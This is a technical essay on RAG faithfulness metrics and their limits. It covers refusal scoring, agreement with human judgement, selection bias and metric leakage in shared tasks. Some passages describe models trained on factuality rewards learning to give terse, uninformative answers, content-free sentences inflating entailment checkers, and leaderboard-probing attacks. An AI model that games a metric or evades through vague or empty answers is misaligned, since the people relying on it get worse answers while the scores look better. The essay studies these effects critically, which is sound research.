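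Santillana repeated the comparison on US weather forecasts, with 150 records per language and five of the models. In English and Spanish, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision and the highest F1. The differences were generally smaller than in Formula 1, which Santillana attributes to weather records having fewer facts to omit.

The study has one author, and no human rated the explanations. On 120 of them, the automatic faithfulness score correlated only moderately with an LLM judge's ratings (Pearson r = 0.55). The list of facts is complete only for the types the software looks for. One model mentioned a named teammate and a title fight that weren't in the data, but still got perfect precision because the extractor doesn't collect claims of that kind.

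The basic point about precision holds regardless of any of this. The study adds evidence that omissions can be large enough to change which system looks best.

### Refusals

RAGAS usually gives "I don't know" a bad score, even though it is the most cautious answer possible, because it makes no claim that a passage could support. If the LLM turns the refusal into a statement, such as "the assistant has no information about Sundays", the score is 0/1, because a library's web page doesn't describe what the chatbot knows. If the LLM extracts no statement, the score is 0/0, which is undefined. The DeepEval rule in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* accepts any claim that the passages don't contradict, so the same refusal should score 1 under that rule.

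In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran RAGAS on 20 responses to questions that the source material often covered only in part. All 20 scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported, along with advice and simple arithmetic on figures in the material. This was a small pilot with a single labeller, but the result is what we would expect from the definition.

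MTRAG's remedy is its adjustment for answerability, which relies on an LLM judge to detect refusals. Katsis and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy at over 97%. This is the full rule:

| | Response answers, at least in part | Response refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages contain a full or partial answer** | Original score | 0 |
| **Passages contain no answer** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the passages give the library's closing time on Fridays (6 p.m.) but don't mention Sundays. Each cell of the table then has a simple case:

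| Question | Response | RL_F before | RL_F after |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it close on Fridays? | At 6 p.m., and parking is free. | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| When does it close on Fridays? | I don't have that information. | 0/1 | 0 |
| Is it open on Sundays? | It closes at 6 p.m. on Fridays. | 1/1 | 0 |
| Is it open on Sundays? | I don't have that information. | 0/1 | 1 |

On the 55 unanswerable questions, GPT-4o's RL_F before the adjustment was 0.19, about the same as the reference answers' 0.18. After the adjustment, GPT-4o scored 0.20 and the reference answers scored 0.87. Each adjusted score on these questions is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so the averages are refusal rates (11 of 55 for GPT-4o and 48 of 55 for the reference answers). The reference-based RB_llm needed the same adjustment, since GPT-4o had scored 0.66 on it beforehand.

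The table also determines when a system scores higher by refusing. Let q be the probability that a question is unanswerable, and s the score a system expects for answering an answerable question. The expected score is q for refusing and (1 − q)s for answering, so refusing scores higher on average when q is greater than s/(1 + s). For a system that expects 0.8, the threshold is 0.44.

Three kinds of response still cause trouble.

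**Partial refusals.** If the passages contain only part of the answer, the original score does not change, even though the response may rightly admit a gap. The reference answer about Doctor Strange begins by admitting that it has no exact count of his films, and RAGAS may well mark that admission as unsupported. This could be one reason the reference answers average 0.71 on partially answerable questions and 0.88 on fully answerable ones.

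Developers often want a model to admit when the supplied material doesn't cover part of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of these uncovered parts. Mohammadi then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to use only the supplied material and to point out any gaps. With that sentence, the model made no unsupported claims on the uncovered parts.

**Requests for clarification.** The best response to an ambiguous question may be another question, which also makes no claim. Rosenthal and colleagues exclude these cases from the three scores and use a separate judge, which checks whether the response asks the user to clarify. (The winning MTRAGEval team, Bondarenko and colleagues, lost ground on such questions.)

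**Vague answers.** *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The passages fully support this answer, and MTRAG's adjustment would not change its score because it isn't a refusal.

### Was faithfulness ever meant to measure usefulness?

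A defender of these metrics can argue that they measure only support, so it is unfair to fault them for missing omissions. Mohammadi takes this view of RAGAS, calling its treatment of refusals a consequence of what it measures rather than a flaw. *FActScore* (2023) also acknowledges the limitation and recommends reporting the score with the percentage of refusals and the average number of facts per response.

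A faithfulness score doesn't need to capture omissions when it is one score among several. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot invents things needs the faithfulness score, and can use other scores to check for omissions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) shows why those other scores matter. Three RAG systems were 97% to 98% accurate when they answered, but their refusal rates differed more than fiftyfold.

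MTRAG's combined score also offers some protection, because its two reference-based scores account for completeness. Suppose GPT-4o gave shorter answers that raised its RL_F from 0.69 to 0.84 but lowered RB_llm from 0.73 to 0.65 and RB_alg from 0.46 to 0.40. Its combined score, the harmonic mean of the three, would fall from 0.60 to 0.57.

Faithfulness alone is not enough to rank systems or select answers, because the score then stands in for overall quality. Jacovi and colleagues addressed this on their leaderboard by having LLM judges check whether each response addressed the request, and counting those that didn't as inaccurate. Scores fell by 1–5%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had led by only 0.2 points, dropped from first place to second. The check was lenient, since a response failed only if all three judges rejected it. The second version of the benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard*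 (2025), keeps the rule with newer judges.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models rewarded for factual accuracy during training learned to avoid errors by giving very short or uninformative answers. A reward for making more claims lengthened the answers but produced the lowest accuracy on three benchmarks.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewarded a model for precision alone. Precision rose by 24.7 points and the answers became more detailed, but a judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the added facts were irrelevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%, with precision still 23.1 points above the original model's.

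The size of these effects is uncertain. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retrained one such method on a smaller budget and got about a tenth of the published gain in precision, while detail fell.

These experiments mostly concern general factual accuracy, not support from supplied passages. Training can also change how a model writes, whereas choosing among finished answers can only pick from what the model already writes, so selection should do less damage. But it still favors the same kind of answer. A selector that uses faithfulness alone will always pick the terse dragonfly answer over the other one.

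## How well the scores agree with human judgement

In the MTRAG benchmark's human study, RL_F correlated at about 0.7 with one set of judgements and 0.01 with another, although the same annotators made both. A claim that a metric agrees with humans therefore means little unless readers know which judgements the researchers used and how they compared them with the metric.

### What agreement can mean

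Four choices have a large effect on the result:

- **The human judgement.** People can rate how well the passages support an answer, or pick the answer they like best. Style and completeness also affect which answer people like, so a faithfulness metric should match ratings of support more closely than preferences.
- **The level.** Besides system-level agreement and instance-level agreement, which compares answers to the same question, researchers can pool the answers to many questions in one list.
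- **The systems.** It is much easier to tell a very good system from a very bad one than to tell two good systems apart.
- **Ties.** A metric may give two answers the same score, and researchers have to decide whether that counts as agreement.

Es and colleagues first tested RAGAS on WikiEval, a dataset of paired answers in which annotators had marked the more faithful answer in each pair. They counted how often RAGAS gave the higher score to the answer the annotators chose. RAGAS was highly accurate on this test and agreed with the annotators more often than a simple 0-to-10 rating from ChatGPT did. Ties are likely with RAGAS, however, because a short answer contains few claims and any fully supported answer scores exactly 1.

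*RAG-Zeval* (2025) uses the same dataset and takes three ways of counting ties from the earlier study. Suppose a metric favours the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs, favours the worse one in 10, and gives equal scores in the other 20:

| How ties count | Agreement |
|---|---|
| As correct (best case) | 90% |
| As half correct (middle case) | 80% |
| As wrong (worst case) | 70% |

A developer who used this metric to choose answers and broke ties at random should expect the middle figure. That may be optimistic for real use, because WikiEval compares a good answer with a poor one, whereas a developer usually has to choose between several decent ones.

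### The MTRAG human study

Katsis and colleagues took five conversations from each of MTRAG's four domains, which gave 159 tasks. For each task, three annotators read the conversation, the passages and three answers: one by GPT-4o, one by Llama 3.1 405B and the human reference answer. The answers were in random order, and the annotators didn't know which was which.

The annotators rated each answer from 1 to 4 for faithfulness, appropriateness, naturalness and completeness. They also compared the answers in pairs, which gave each system a win-rate. These are the results for the 152 tasks that the passages answered at least in part:

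| Answers | Win-rate | Faithfulness | Completeness | RL_F | RB_llm | RB_alg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 59.3% | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.4% | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

At the system level, RL_F ranks the three in the same order as the win-rate does. This is weak evidence, because only six orders are possible and the two models are nearly tied.

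The correlations for single answers tell us more. They are Spearman coefficients, weighted to correct for an imbalance in the ratings:

| Human judgement | Correlation with RL_F |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | about 0.7 |
| Completeness | about 0.6 |
| Naturalness | about 0.35 |
| Appropriateness | about 0.3 |
| All four ratings combined | about 0.6 |
| Win-rate | 0.01 |

Even Bert-K-Precision, which only measures similarity to the passages, did about as well as RL_F on faithfulness. The two reference-based scores did better on win-rate, though not by much in absolute terms (0.33 for RB_llm and 0.24 for RB_alg). A judge that rated overall quality without a reference did worst, at −0.17, because it favoured machine-generated text.

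#### Why the two figures differ so much

People like answers for reasons other than faithfulness, and Katsis and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating faithfulness alone is incomplete. But this can be only part of the explanation, because RL_F still has a correlation of about 0.6 with the combined rating, which also covers completeness, naturalness and appropriateness.

The rest of the gap may arise because a win-rate compares answers to the same question, while the correlation with the ratings presumably pools answers to all the questions. With only two models in that analysis, a correlation within one question could only be 1, −1 or undefined. Both models tend to write worse answers to hard questions, so a metric that detects this can correlate with the pooled ratings even if it can't tell which of two answers to the same question is better.

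An invented example shows how far this can go. Two systems, A and B, answer three questions:

| Question | System | Human rating | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 4.0 | 0.90 |
| Easy | B | 3.7 | 0.95 |
| Medium | A | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| Medium | B | 2.7 | 0.75 |
| Hard | A | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Hard | B | 1.7 | 0.50 |

Spearman's coefficient between the metric and the human scores is 0.83 over the six answers, yet the metric scores the worse answer higher on all three questions, so anyone who used it to choose between A and B would choose wrongly each time.

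We don't know that RL_F behaves like this on MTRAG. The win-rate measures preference, so the 0.01 doesn't show that RL_F fails to score the more faithful of two answers to the same question higher. The two figures may also cover different answers, since the researchers left the reference answers out of the correlations with the ratings and don't mention doing so for the win-rate. Still, the 0.7 is weaker support for using RL_F to choose among candidate answers than it appears.

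#### How reliable the human ratings are

Katsis and colleagues report 89.6% agreement between annotators on faithfulness and 87.4% on pairwise comparisons. For the ratings, they counted the annotators as agreeing on a task if all three gave the same score, or if two did and the third was one point away.

This rule is lenient for a four-point scale. If the annotators used only 3 and 4, any three ratings would pass, even random ones. The models' average faithfulness was 3.5, so most ratings were probably 3 or 4. The 89.6% therefore doesn't establish that the annotators agreed closely, though they may well have.

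#### The 2026 repeat

Rosenthal and colleagues repeated the correlation analysis when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The correlations with human judgements stayed about the same or improved slightly, so the results don't depend on one proprietary model that its owner could withdraw.

However, the repeat changed the judge and apparently kept the same human ratings, so it still covers answers by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two models from 2024. It doesn't test whether the judge agrees with people about answers from newer systems, whose mistakes may be rarer and harder to spot.

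For the contest, IBM's organisers planned a human evaluation of all the Task C systems on about 20 tasks. If each task gave one comparison, a win-rate near 50% would have a standard error of √(0.25/20), or about 11 percentage points, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4o and the human reference answers in the MTRAG study. An evaluation of this size could identify a system that performed very badly, but it couldn't settle the order of the leading teams.

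### Tests of other metrics and newer judges

#### RAGAS with GPT-5.1

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 as the judge for RAGAS faithfulness. Two experts in RAG evaluation independently scored 50 answers to questions from three public datasets. Their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with each other and more than 0.77 with RAGAS.

A recent judge agrees with people fairly well, but clearly less than two experts agree with each other. The sample is small, at 50 answers, so the correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.86.

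The paper acknowledges a more serious limit. Its main experiment compares 122 versions of a RAG system, but the human scores cover fewer than one answer for every two versions. They can support the claim that RAGAS scores single answers sensibly, but they can't confirm that it ranks the 122 versions correctly.

#### Answers with deliberate errors

Researchers can avoid collecting human ratings by damaging good answers in known ways and checking whether the score falls. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues took 100 questions with correct answers from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches. An LLM paraphrased each answer and then wrote four versions, each with more errors than the last.

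In one example, the correct answer says that the American colonies adopted the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776. The first damaged version changes the date to August 5, and the next also changes the year to 1781. By the last version, the answer calls Independence Day an unofficial event and says the colonies escaped Spanish rule.

A good metric should give lower scores as the errors increase, so the ideal correlation is −1:

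| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS factual correctness with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| An LLM splits the answer and an entailment model checks the claims (two versions) | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |
| An LLM judge gives a single rating (six models) | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |

Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one worked better than asking for a single rating. The average RAGAS score also fell from 1 to about 0.2 over the five versions, close to the share of facts the most damaged version was designed to keep. The judges' weaker results fit a 2024 study by Doddapaneni and colleagues, which Gharsallah and colleagues cite. In that study, LLM judges on average missed deliberate drops in quality in more than half of cases.

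Unlike the MTRAG ratings, this test compares versions of an answer to the same question. But it tests RAGAS factual correctness, not RL_F. RAGAS factual correctness needs a reference because it splits both the answer and a human-written answer into claims and compares the two sets. The result supports the method of splitting an answer into claims and checking them, but we have to assume that it still holds when passages replace the reference.

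These versions are also easier to rank than real answers, because each one keeps most of the earlier errors and adds more. A metric that detects only some of the errors can still put the versions in the right order. Two candidate answers from good models are more likely to contain one small error each, in different places.

#### Metrics that learn from human judgements

Some researchers improve agreement by building human judgements into the metric. Malin and colleagues trained a model to combine many existing metrics into one score that predicts human ratings. They collected 100 human judgements in each of three areas (question answering, questions about conversations, and summaries of conversations). The combined score correlated more strongly with human judgements than the single metrics did in every area tested.

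The best single metric for question answering was an LLM's rating on a numerical scale, which reached a correlation of 0.815 on short answers. Most metrics did worse on long answers, the kind MTRAG uses.

Two features of the study may make agreement look better than it would be in practice. Raters could abstain when they weren't sure whether an answer was faithful, and the analysis left out those answers, which are presumably the hardest for a metric too. All the answers also came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the study doesn't show whether a metric can be used to choose between different models' answers to a question.

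Vectara, which sells RAG software, has published a leaderboard of models' hallucination rates since 2023. The leaderboard originally used HHEM, a detector Vectara trained itself. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, found limits in existing detectors and introduced FaithJudge, an LLM judge that draws on a pool of examples in which people have marked the hallucinations. They report that this substantially improves automatic evaluation. A new version of the leaderboard uses FaithJudge for summaries, question answering and text written from data.

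Both methods need people to label examples first, and it is unclear how well the labels transfer. Examples of hallucinations in news summaries may not help a judge much with a bank's help pages, and labels for one generation of models may not cover the mistakes that newer models make.

### When unsupported claims are rare

Metrics seem to do worst at finding the few unsupported claims in an otherwise good answer, which is the task developers most want them to do.

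*ragR* compared its version of RAGAS with two human annotators in three experiments. For faithfulness, they gave the same verdict on 90% to 93% of statements, which is close to how often the annotators agreed with each other. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.26, −0.01 and 0.30. The formula is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

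Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose people mark five of 100 statements as unsupported, and the metric marks five others. People and the metric agree on the remaining 90, so the observed agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05.

A checker that accepted every statement would find no errors, but it would still agree with people on 95% of the statements, which is higher raw agreement than the real checker achieves.

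Some statisticians object that kappa is too harsh when one verdict is very common, so *ragR* also reports AC1, a coefficient designed for this situation, and gets 0.89 to 0.93. AC1 may be the fairer figure for judging a whole system. But the kappas are low because the metric and the annotators rarely marked the same statements as unsupported. If two candidate answers differ only in one or two doubtful claims, the verdicts on those claims decide which answer scores higher.

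*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found a similar pattern in a RAG system in commercial use. Three annotators rated 100 answers for faithfulness from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.78. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters, was 0.01. The paper attributes the low alpha to the lack of variation in the ratings rather than to real disagreement.

The LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, gave an average score of 4.82 and differed from the average human rating by 0.18 points per answer. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would have done almost as well, differing by 0.22.

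The judge's Spearman correlation with the average human rating was 0.59. This is hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.01, because the average of three raters who barely agree should be mostly noise. Some annotators may have been stricter than others but ranked the answers similarly, which would lower alpha and leave the ranking of the averages largely intact.

Human labels can also be wrong, and a metric is then penalized for a correct score. Gharsallah and colleagues describe a check from the 2022 TRUE benchmark, in which Honovich and colleagues examined 80 examples that all three of their best metrics had apparently misclassified. They found that the human annotation was wrong in 35 of them. Low agreement on hard cases therefore partly reflects how hard those cases are for people to label.

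### Close competitors

The choice of systems can change a correlation as much as the choice of metric. Suppose that people and a metric both score eight systems:

| System | Human rating (1–4) | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 0.84 |
| B | 3.7 | 0.88 |
| C | 3.6 | 0.82 |
| D | 3.5 | 0.86 |
| E | 2.9 | 0.62 |
| F | 2.4 | 0.66 |
| G | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| H | 1.4 | 0.48 |

The metric looks very good over all eight systems and has no value for ranking the top four:

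| Coefficient | All eight | Top four |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.95 | 0 |
| Spearman | 0.83 | 0 |
| Kendall | 0.64 | 0 |

The eight systems make 28 pairs. In 16 of these, one system is from the top four and the other from the bottom four, and the metric orders all 16 correctly. These easy pairs produce most of the correlation. Of the six pairs within the top four, the metric orders three correctly, as many as we'd expect by chance.

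Statisticians call this effect range restriction. It needs no change in the metric's accuracy. If the metric's errors are about the same size for good and bad systems, then narrowing the range of true quality leaves less for the metric to detect, while the errors stay as large as before. Let r be the correlation over the full range, and let u be the spread (standard deviation) of the human ratings in the narrower group divided by their spread in the full group. For a linear relation, the expected correlation in the narrower group is:

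r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.32 when the spread shrinks to a quarter. In the invented example, u is 0.13 and r is 0.95, so the formula gives 0.36 for the top four. The numbers I chose give 0 instead, but a real result could easily be that low because chance strongly affects a correlation over four systems.

Real leaderboards contain groups of models with scores just as close. Rosenthal and colleagues scored 13 models on answers written from the reference passages. The models' RL_F scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.65, with eight between 0.60 and 0.65. The human-written answers scored 0.85, so including them in a test of the metric would add 13 easy comparisons, one with each model.

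The eight close models were much further apart on RB_llm, ranging from 0.55 to 0.76. RB_llm measures more than faithfulness, so this doesn't prove that RL_F ranks them wrongly. But a high correlation over a wide range of systems doesn't guarantee that a system leading by 0.01 or 0.02 on RL_F is more faithful.

Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting agreement separately for the strongest systems, or for pairs of systems with similar scores. This requires more human ratings because the differences between those systems are smaller.

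### Answers chosen for their scores

All of these studies measure how well the metric agrees with human judgement on answers that had not been selected using the metric. If a developer generates several answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one, agreement on the kept answers can be worse, even if the original study was sound.

Each score S is the answer's true faithfulness Q plus an error E. When answers aren't selected by score, the errors are positive for some and negative for others, and they roughly cancel out over many questions. The answer with the highest S tends to have a high Q, but it also tends to have a positive E. Picking the highest-scoring answer therefore raises the score more than it raises faithfulness.

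Suppose Q and E are independent and normally distributed, and ρ is the correlation between S and Q among answers to the same question. Then, on average, a fraction ρ² of the chosen answer's lead over the other candidates is real, and the rest is error.

Suppose a developer generates ten candidates per question, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. The best score will be about 0.15 above the average:

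| Correlation within a question (ρ) | Rise in score | Real rise in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

The score rises by the same amount in every row, so the developer can't tell from the score alone which row applies. Pooled studies don't measure the relevant correlation, which is between scores and human judgements of answers to the same question.

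The rule is optimistic if some kinds of answer reliably score too high. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ramprasad and Wallace that sentences with no real content, such as those beginning "the document discusses", can raise scores from two trained entailment checkers, AlignScore and MiniCheck. These sentences had less effect on prompted LLMs. Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that a metric can track real errors closely and still be exploited in this way, but their own test doesn't check for it.

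Flaws like these can be too rare to affect an ordinary validation study. Suppose one answer in 50 has a feature that gives it an undeserved top score. A study of 50 answers would contain about one of them, which would hardly change the correlation. But if a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten candidates, there is an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) that at least one has the feature, so flawed answers would make up 18% of those chosen instead of 2%.

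This can happen even when the developer has no intent to cheat and doesn't know about the flaw. The developer's metric can also differ from the evaluator's, as long as the two make some of the same mistakes. The winning MTRAGEval team, Bondarenko and colleagues, chose its answers with its own GPT-4o-mini judge, so the effect on its official score depends on how many errors that judge shares with the organisers' metrics.

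## Why a score that needs no reference can leak

MTRAGEval teams could compute RL_F before the deadline and use it to pick their answers. Bondarenko and colleagues call the possible result metric leakage, which means that information from the evaluation procedure enters the outputs it will evaluate.

The organisers publish the metric and the participant runs it, so its verdicts, including the mistaken ones, influence the participant's answers. This is leakage even though nobody gives away a secret.

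### How metric leakage differs from similar problems

Several other problems can also make a benchmark score too high:

| Problem | What information reaches the system | Does it break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers in the training data | The test questions and their answers | Often an accident; usually yes if deliberate |
| A shortcut in the inputs | A clue to the answer that the organisers left in by mistake | No |
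| Repeated leaderboard queries | Facts about the hidden answers, by way of the official scores | Not within the submission limit |
| Deliberate cheating | Anything that the rules withhold | Yes |
| Metric leakage | The metric's verdicts on the participant's own candidates | Usually not |

A model that has seen the test answers in training can repeat them from memory. Organisers can prevent this by writing new questions, as they did for MTRAGEval. New questions don't prevent metric leakage, because a participant can score candidate answers to any question it receives.

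A shortcut is a property of the test inputs, and a system can exploit it without computing any score. In MTRAGEval, for example, an empty list of passages indicated that a question was unanswerable.

Cheating can involve any kind of information, and it is cheating because the rules forbid it. A participant might obtain the reference answers or the organisers' private judge prompt, or have people write the answers.

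#### Repeated leaderboard queries

Leaderboards are the closest comparison, because their scores also feed back into the system. Many contests hide the test answers but report a score for each submission. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. A participant answers "yes" to all of them, then resubmits with the first answer changed to "no". The score rises if the correct answer is "no" and falls if it is "yes". By changing one answer at a time, the participant can learn all 100 answers in 101 submissions.

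Ordinary trial and error produces a weaker version of the same effect. Hardt (2017) explains in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that when developers use feedback from a test set to improve a model, the model comes to depend on the test data, which violates an assumption of the usual confidence bounds.

In practice the damage is often small. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of over 100 Kaggle contests that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary leaderboard use. One explanation is that developers mostly respond to clear improvements on the best score so far, which limits how much they learn about the test set.

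Allouah and Duchi argue that this protection weakens when a leaderboard reports several criteria, because many more submissions can then be the best at something. They attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of systems that switched at random between two models, and then combined these systems by majority vote. They counted how often the result came first on the reused test questions but not on held-out ones:

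- When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials on average.
- When it revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten across the board, it happened in 95%.

The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

MTRAGEval avoided this problem by hiding the official results until the end. Other organisers can limit the number of submissions, or release a new score only when it clearly beats the old record, as *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes. Organisers have no such control over a metric that participants run on their own computers.

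Metric leakage is also harder to detect than overfitting to a leaderboard. Overfitting exploits chance features of one test set, so the score should drop on fresh questions. But a participant who selects answers with the metric can keep doing so on fresh questions, where the metric will probably make the same kinds of mistakes. The score can therefore stay high on a new or larger test set.

#### Selecting answers openly

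Choosing among candidate outputs by a score, called reranking, is a normal way to build a better system.

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe a contest entry in which two language models each wrote eight translations of every document. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the translations in pairs without a reference, and the team submitted the one with the best record. This took 142 judge calls per document.

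WMT26 had human evaluators, so the selection could help only if people also thought the chosen translations were better. If the organisers had ranked the entries with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same procedure would have leaked the metric into the submission. Metric leakage therefore depends on both how the participant chooses the outputs and how the organisers evaluate them.

### Two meanings of "scoring the submission set"

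The submission set consists of the test inputs and the outputs a participant prepares for official scoring. Computing a metric over this set can mean two things, only one of which is metric leakage.

#### A participant scores its own candidates

Suppose a team has three models, and each answers the same three questions. The team computes the faithfulness of all nine answers:

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best |
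|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 (B) |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 (C) |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.00 (A) |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The best single model averages 0.85. If the team uses per-instance selection, submitting the best-scoring answer to each question, its average rises to 1.00, although no model has improved and nobody has seen a reference answer.

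A team could also use the averages to choose one model for the whole test, which here would be model A. The metric then influences the submission much less, because the team makes one choice instead of one per question. Making this choice on training questions is ordinary development, although it may still favour a model whose style suits the metric.

#### An organiser's score depends on the other submissions

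Some contests rescale each system's score according to the scores of its competitors. For example, the organisers' *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) linearly rescaled the scores on each of two metrics to run from 1 (best) to the number of systems (worst), then averaged the two.

In this invented example, system D enters late. Higher is better on the two metrics, and lower is better on the combined score:

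| System | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Combined score without D | Combined score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.55 | 3.00 | 2.80 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.55 | – | 4.00 |

A beats B until D is added, and then B beats A, although the outputs of A and B haven't changed. D did so badly on metric 1 that it stretched the range from 0.10 to 0.50. A's lead of 0.05 on that metric therefore shrinks from half the range to a tenth, while B's lead of 0.05 on metric 2 is still a quarter of the range.

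A year later, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) used a formula less sensitive to very weak systems. For each metric, it subtracts the median from each system's score and divides by the difference between the best score and the 25th percentile. A system's result still depends on which other systems take part.

This kind of dependence can make a ranking unstable, but participants can't use it to find out which of their answers the metric would score highest. It also doesn't arise in MTRAGEval, where a system's score is the harmonic mean of its own three results. The rest of this section is about participants who score their own candidate answers.

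WMT25 had that problem too. Kocmi and colleagues warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank candidates with metrics, and that optimising for the metrics can inflate scores. Some participants had used one of the ranking's LLM judges as a reward in training. The human evaluation was to replace the automatic ranking, but the organisers could afford it for only about 18 systems per language pair. They chose most of these by their automatic scores, so an inflated score could get a system into the human evaluation.

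### The argument of Deutsch, Dror and Roth

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that this weakness is built into every reference-less metric. Let x be the input and y a possible output. For RL_F, x is the question with its passages, and y is an answer. The argument has four steps:

1. A reference-less metric is a function M(x, y). It takes an input and an output, and returns a number.
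2. A text generator also relies on a function of x and y, which scores possible outputs. A translation model, for example, assigns each possible translation a probability. A search procedure then looks for an output with a high score.
3. M can therefore play the same role as the generator's scoring function. Some procedure finds the output that maximises M, even if the only one available is to try every possible output.
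4. This procedure needs only x and M. A participant has both at test time, so it can run the procedure, or a cheaper approximation, on the test questions.

So we already know the best possible system according to M, which is M itself combined with a good enough search. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that people who compete on the metric are competing to search better rather than to build better models.

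A reference-based metric has the form M(x, y, y*), where y* is the reference answer. Step 4 fails for such a metric because the organisers keep y* hidden, so the participant can't compute the score.

The protection is only partial, since a participant can guess at y*. Minimum Bayes risk decoding generates many candidates, compares each one with the others as if they were references, and keeps the one most similar to the rest on average. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias outputs towards a particular metric. But this decoding method only approximates the reference-based score, whereas a participant can optimise a reference-less score directly.

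#### What the argument leaves open

Maximising M is harmful only if M makes mistakes that a search will find, and none of the four steps shows that M makes such mistakes. If M agreed perfectly with human judgement, the output with the highest M would be the best answer, and everyone should want systems that find it. Whether a search will find mistakes in M is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between metrics.

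The premise is easy to confirm for faithfulness. An irrelevant sentence copied from a passage should get the highest possible RL_F on any answerable question, so maximising the metric doesn't require a search. By contrast, the output that maximises a translation metric will usually at least be an attempt at a translation.

The argument also concerns the best of all possible outputs, while a participant usually chooses among a few answers from capable models. Those answers are mostly sensible attempts at the question, so selecting among them can't lead to as bad an answer as an unlimited search could. The argument shows that a reference-less score can leak, but not how much quality a given team gains or loses by selecting on it.

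### The experiments

Deutsch and colleagues tested three metrics from 2020 and 2021:

- Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability according to a multilingual translation model. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.
- COMET-QE is a model trained to predict human ratings of translations.
- QuestEval, the question-answering metric described earlier, scores summaries.

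The translations came from the systems entered at WMT in 2019, and the summaries from two datasets with 16 and 25 summarisation systems.

#### Three ways to search

Prism-src contains a translation model, so Deutsch and colleagues optimised its score directly by having that model translate the test sentences. They used beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps only the most probable partial versions at each step.

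For QuestEval, greedy selection built a summary from the document's sentences. At each step it added the sentence that raised the score the most, until the summary reached a set length.

**Reranking.** They had an existing model write several candidates, scored them all with the metric and kept the highest-scoring one. This works with any reference-less metric. It is the same as the per-instance selection in the table above, except that one model writes all the candidates.

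#### Results

In every test, the search produced outputs that scored higher than those of any competing system. On German-to-English translation, the best WMT entry had a COMET-QE score of 0.347. Reranking the output of one existing model reached 0.478, 38% higher.

The outputs didn't seem correspondingly good. On reference-based metrics they were often average or worse, and the QuestEval summaries were among the worst on one of the two datasets.

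The German sentence "er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater" means that he only has quite a hangover. *Kater* can also mean a tomcat, and the search produced "he has only one powerful cat". Prism-src scored this translation −0.4 and the correct human translation −1.6.

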